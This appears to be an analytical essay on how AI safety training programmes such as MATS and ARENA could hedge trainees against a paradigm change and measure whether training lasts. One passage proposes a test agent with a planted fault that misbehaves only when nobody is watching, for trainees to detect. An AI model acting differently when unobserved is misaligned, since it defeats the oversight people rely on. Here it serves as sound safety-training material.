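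Reasoning from today's newcomers to tomorrow's has a serious weakness, because a new paradigm will at first have none of the exercises and software that help people learn today. Experienced researchers may have an advantage at that stage. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding agents than juniors do, because the seniors notice bad designs that juniors accept. A year is a plausible retraining time for a good researcher who has someone to learn from, but optimistic for the first people to work in the new paradigm.

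### Hedging each trainee or the whole cohort

A programme could make every trainee a little less specialised, or it could let most of them specialise in language models while a few do work that would stay useful if language models were replaced. If each person's contribution simply added to the total, the programme should give every place to whichever kind of trainee had the higher expected value. A mixed cohort is better only if the first few people in a neglected area contribute more than the next few would, or if those few can help the other trainees after a paradigm change.

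An example with 40 trainees shows how much this help could matter. Assume again a 10% hazard and ten-year careers, and assume that specialists need two years to retrain on their own. In one version, the programme hedges all 40. In the other, 36 specialise in language models and four work on a different kind of system or on theory that applies to any system. Each of the four is worth 0.5 a year before the change and 0.9 after it. With their help, the other 36 can retrain in one year.

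| Choice | Cost before the change | Gain after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge all 40 trainees | 37.9 | 14.2 |
| Give four trainees a different speciality | 12.6 | 12.0 |

Neither choice quite breaks even, but hedging the cohort provides most of the benefit for a third of the cost. That option would break even if the four were worth just under 0.53 a year before the change instead of 0.5. The result depends on the four teaching their colleagues, whose faster retraining accounts for about half of the 12.0. Each of the four would have to help nine people, which is a lot to ask given that MATS plans for nearly one mentor per fellow.

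The gain also disappears if the four leave the field before the change comes. Hedging everyone reduces this risk, since some of the 40 will surely stay. It also suits a programme that can't find stable jobs for unusual specialists, provided the hedge is the one-off kind that takes few resources.

### Who should pay?

If programmes leave the decision to trainees, too few will probably choose to hedge. *Specialists and Generalists* (Anderson, 2011) models people who decide which skills to learn before they know which problem they will face. In the model, entering a second discipline has a fixed cost, so generalists end up with fewer skills, but barriers between disciplines prevent specialists from working on problems outside their field.

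For example, suppose a specialist learns three skills and a generalist two, and that each skill has a 20% chance of solving a given problem. A specialist then solves about 49% of problems in their own discipline and none in the other, while a generalist solves 36% of problems in either. Specialising makes sense for an individual if more than 74% of problems will be in one discipline. But ten specialists in the same discipline mostly duplicate one another's successes, and leave every problem in the other unsolved. A group of ten would do better as generalists unless about 99% of the problems were in that one discipline. Between 74% and 99%, sensible individual choices leave the group with too few generalists, and Anderson concludes that subsidising generalists would be worthwhile.

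The same numbers also support hedging across the cohort by training specialists in each discipline. Five specialists in each would together solve about 96% of problems, compared with 99% for ten generalists, but few of them would choose the less popular discipline without a subsidy. The model also favors generalists by assuming they can use every skill they have on every problem, which a trainee who knew some learning theory and some circuit tracing couldn't count on.

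Trainees in unfashionable subjects already carry much of the risk, though everyone benefits if a change comes. It seems fair to ask trainees for a few days of extra study, which could help their careers, but not to ask them to accept years of weaker job prospects. A programme that does ask them to accept this should explain the odds and find someone to pay for it.

Programmes can easily make small changes, such as revising a few days of teaching or letting some fellows change agenda. They are badly placed to do more, because funders and applicants judge them partly by how many of their graduates find jobs. A programme that placed fewer graduates in order to prepare for an uncertain future would look worse than its competitors for as long as language models remained the dominant paradigm.

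Funders should therefore bear the larger costs, since they can look across several programmes and support people between jobs. Ord asks funders in particular to consider the whole portfolio of work. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that projects aimed at short timelines have special advantages because they are more concrete and more neglected. A funder could pay for a few long-term posts in areas that don't depend on language models and leave most trainees to specialise.

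Funders could also promise to pay for retraining. At MATS's extension rates, a year's support costs about $188,000 per person, including computing, or $7.5 million for a cohort of 40. The funder would spend this only if the paradigm changed, and would spend less if employers kept some of the researchers on. It would need to agree the terms in advance, since a six-month wait for a grant would stretch a year of retraining to eighteen months. The money would be of little use without anyone to teach the researchers, so a funder that makes this promise should also pay for the long-term posts.

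## Testing whether training has prepared people for a change

A funder who pays to prepare trainees for a possible paradigm change will want to know whether the training worked, preferably before the change happens. Programmes collect plenty of data on their trainees, but nearly all of it measures how well they work on today's systems.

### What programmes measure now

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. ARENA's participants in May and June 2026 rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of ten, and the MATS fellows of winter 2023–24 rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2. Programmes also ask people how much they have improved, and the same MATS fellows reported gains of between one and two points out of ten in depth, breadth and taste. To check its self-ratings, ARENA asks participants at the end how accurately they judged their skills at the start. Most thought they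 had been about right, but a significant minority had underestimated their skills, which makes their improvement look larger than it was.

Mentors are probably better judges. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors assessed 56 of that winter's MATS fellows and thought that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team and 16% could found a research organisation. Programmes also count what people do afterwards. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, by MATS, credits its alumni with more than 220 papers. MATS says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in the field. Its call for summer 2026 applicants put the figure at about 80% for those who had finished before 2025.

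A fellow who had learned only to trace circuits in a transformer, using one piece of software, could do well on all of these measures. They could enjoy the programme, feel much more skilled, please a mentor who uses the same software, publish a paper and join a team that works the same way. The share of alumni still in the field comes closest to a test of durability, because people who finished in 2022 have had to keep up with four years of change. But the field has grown since then, and someone can keep a job in it without using much of what they learned.

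### What mentors' ratings tell us

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May, provides rare evidence of what mentors' ratings measure. It names no author or publisher, and MATS's site doesn't seem to link to it. Someone at MATS very probably produced it, because it uses private mentor evaluations and five cohorts of applications, matches MATS's figure for the size of the summer 2026 cohort, and recommends changes to the next round of selection. Some of its notes, such as one about saving a bug to "project memory", suggest that an AI assistant did part of the work. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, so the tables deserve more trust, but neither should count as an official statement by MATS.

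One of the analyses, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, compares the ratings with what MATS knew about fellows when they applied, such as education and coding scores. This information explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the winter 2024–25 cohort, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The commentary's figure of less than 25% is true only of the earliest cohort. Each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the fit is luck and the true figures are probably lower. No single feature predicted the ratings well in all three cohorts.

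A general coding test predicted whom MATS admitted but not how mentors later rated them. Coding skill may still be useful, since mentors rated only the people who got in. In winter 2023–24, 40% of those admitted had a perfect score, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Applications leave out most of what determines performance, so a programme that let fellows choose between a hedged syllabus and an ordinary one couldn't make the two groups comparable by adjusting for their applications. To evaluate the hedge, it would have to assign fellows at random.

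Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applies principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of ratings that rise and fall together. If the four ratings were unrelated, the largest combination would account for about 25% of the variation. In four cohorts it accounted for between 60% and 69%, and all four ratings contributed about equally. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed with a fellow marks everything up. But good researchers may actually be good at all four, and one mentor's ratings can't show which explanation is right. Another 21% to 23% of the variation follows a second pattern, so mentors make some other distinction, but the cohorts are too small to show what it is. Either way, if a programme gave up some depth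 for breadth, these ratings probably wouldn't show it.

The ratings are also a poor way to compare cohorts. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Someone from MATS had written earlier, in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, had consistently increased. Fellows could have improved without their ratings rising if mentors expected more as cohorts got better, but then a better syllabus wouldn't raise the ratings either.

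### A timed task on an unfamiliar system

MATS already gives applicants a test that is a little like a test of durability. For summer 2026, 393 applicants took a research-taste test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction, the "nanobot scenario". *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports almost no correlation (0.03) between their scores and the main application score, so the test may measure something that a CV doesn't. But applicants don't get to learn about the scenario and try again, so the test can't measure how fast they learn.

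A programme could instead give trainees a working AI system of a kind that none of them has studied, with a short manual and two days to investigate it. An outsider could build the system, for example by evolving a small agent instead of training it by gradient descent, and letting it keep changing during the test. The builder would plant a fault, such as bad behaviour that appears only when nobody is watching. Every few hours, trainees would predict what the agent will do in 20 new situations, and the programme would score how quickly their predictions improve and how long they take to find the fault. A trainee who goes from 6 correct predictions to 16 is learning faster than one who goes from 9 to 12, even though the second knew more at the start. This test follows Bransford and Schwartz's proposal to measure how well people learn something new.

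The test needs questions with known answers because experts disagree so much when they judge research. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals. Their preferences agreed only 53% of the time at first, hardly better than chance, and 68% after they had discussed their differences and dropped the judgements they weren't confident about. If a panel scored trainees' "taste" on an unfamiliar system, the scores would probably be too noisy to show whether the training had worked.

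The natural comparison is between trainees from the same cohort whom the programme has randomly assigned to the old syllabus or the revised one. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about

16 / d²

people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting half a standard deviation takes 64 people per group, so a MATS cohort of 120 would nearly be large enough. ARENA, with 26 participants, could detect only an enormous difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, and would have to combine five cohorts to detect half a standard deviation. Both groups should also take a version with a different system before the course, so that the programme can allow for differences in ability.

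AI assistants are the most awkward confounder. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average were not significantly faster. Their quiz scores were 17% lower, according to Anthropic. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated what they could do alone afterwards. In MATS's research-taste test, the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2, close to the top group's 64.4.

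Banning AI would make the task unrealistic, since researchers will use it after a change of paradigm. A programme could run one supervised round without AI and another with it, and give the task to an AI working alone as a baseline. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) provides some support for the AI-free round. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and found patterns consistent with AI-free contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and screening out those who use it as a substitute for practice.

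Some confounders would remain. A physicist may have seen a similar system before, trainees on different syllabuses will talk to one another, and instructors who know what the test contains may teach to it. Even a clean result would cover only two days of work on a small system, whereas a new paradigm would require years. Still, a hedge that makes no difference on this task is unlikely to help much with a harder one.

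### Following early cohorts through past changes

The move to reasoning models in 2024, and then to agents that carry out long tasks, has already tested earlier training. In early to mid 2024, just before the first of these changes, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which finished in 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment. This is a useful baseline, but only 46% of alumni replied. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed. A follow-up therefore has to trace people by name instead of relying on them to reply.

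Researchers would first read each alumnus's original project and record what it assumed about AI, without knowing what the person did later. They would then measure how long each person took to produce useful work on reasoning models or agents. The main comparison would be within each cohort, between people whose projects relied on assumptions that failed and people whose projects didn't. Researchers could also compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place, to test whether the programme itself helped.

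*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) did something similar on a larger scale, following more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the deep learning revolution that began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but from 2013 their work had less impact. Those who had been successful before, or belonged to established teams, were slower to adapt. A programme that counted only papers would have given its highest ratings to many researchers who were adapting poorly to the change.

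Studies can easily miss people who leave a field. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares where established language-processing researchers published before and after 2021. It started with 5,403 people and kept the 4,181 who had published on the subject since. That is reasonable for a study of where people publish, but the excluded 23% are the most important people to find when studying whether training lasts.

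The study could mislead in other ways. Some mentors both attract more adaptable fellows and choose more durable projects. AI coding tools improved over the same years and may have made switching easier for everyone. Above all, reasoning models and agents are forms of drift, so people who coped with them have shown only that they can adapt while the language model stays in place. With only about 156 alumni from those four programmes, the study could detect large differences and suggest explanations, but it probably couldn't confirm any of them.

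### Measuring pivots in alumni's papers

Hill and colleagues' pivot measure compares the journals that a new paper cites with those cited in its author's recent work. It could show whether hedged alumni lose less when they move. For example, if the share of influential papers fell from 8% to 3% among ordinary alumni who made large pivots, and from 7% to 5% among hedged ones, hedging would have reduced the fall by three percentage points. A matched group of young safety researchers who never attended the programme would show how much of either fall was typical of the field.

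There are too few papers to compare the groups by counting hits. If 5% of MATS's 220 or so papers were hits by Hill and colleagues' standard, there would be only 11 to divide between the groups. Each paper's citation rank among papers of the same age would give more information. Journal lists also suit this field badly, so it would be better to use the text of the papers to measure how far a researcher has moved, as Bao and colleagues did. Many alumni have published only once or twice, so there is almost no earlier work to measure a pivot from, and people who join companies may stop publishing.

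The direction of a move matters as well as its size. Researchers ordinarily tend to lose impact when they pivot, but in the deep learning revolution those who moved furthest from their old work had the most impact per author. Work on fashionable topics can attract more citations, although Bao and colleagues' result holds after adjusting for topic popularity. Newcomers may also face doubts that have little to do with their work. Xiang and colleagues point out that doctoral applicants are penalised for pivoting before they have any reputation to lose, perhaps because evaluators doubt that they fit. For now, this measure is easy to add to a follow-up of early cohorts but too weak to be the only basis for judging a programme.

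### Signs of failure

Some failures will show up before any of these tests are run. Fellows on a 2024 extension told MATS that they relied on TransformerLens for interpretability and Inspect for evaluations. Using good software is fine, but it is a bad sign if graduates can use only one library. An instructor can check by asking them to repeat an analysis on a model that the library doesn't support. Since an AI assistant may write the code, graduates should also explain what the library calculated and predict how the result will differ for the new model.

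Rotation has failed if it produces people with wide knowledge and no finished work, but a programme shouldn't judge this too soon. The fellows on that extension felt they had only begun to build momentum in their first ten weeks. By May 2026, 62% of the summer 2024 fellows who left after the programme had published something, compared with 94% of those who stayed for an extension. Only 14% of the winter 2026 fellows had published, mostly because they had had so little time. The fair comparison is between rotated and unrotated fellows from the same cohort, a year or more after the programme. If clearly fewer of the rotated fellows have finished something that other people can use, rotation is taking too much time from their work.

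A programme can have a high overall employment figure and still lose all its theorists. If 75% of a cohort of 120 stay in the field, 30 people leave, and those 30 could include all 12 of the cohort's theorists. Programmes should report how many theorists remain after one, two and five years separately from the overall figure, and ask those who left whether they wanted to go. If most left because nobody would pay them, training more theorists won't help.

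A programme can count how many of its places depend on each assumption, so the easiest weakness to find in advance is a portfolio whose streams would all fail together. It can also run a drill in which organisers ask mentors to suppose that, from Monday, the newest models no longer reason in readable language. Each mentor has an hour to write down what their fellows would do next. If most mentors answer that their fellows would wait for someone to make the reasoning readable again, the programme is less varied than its list of streams suggests.
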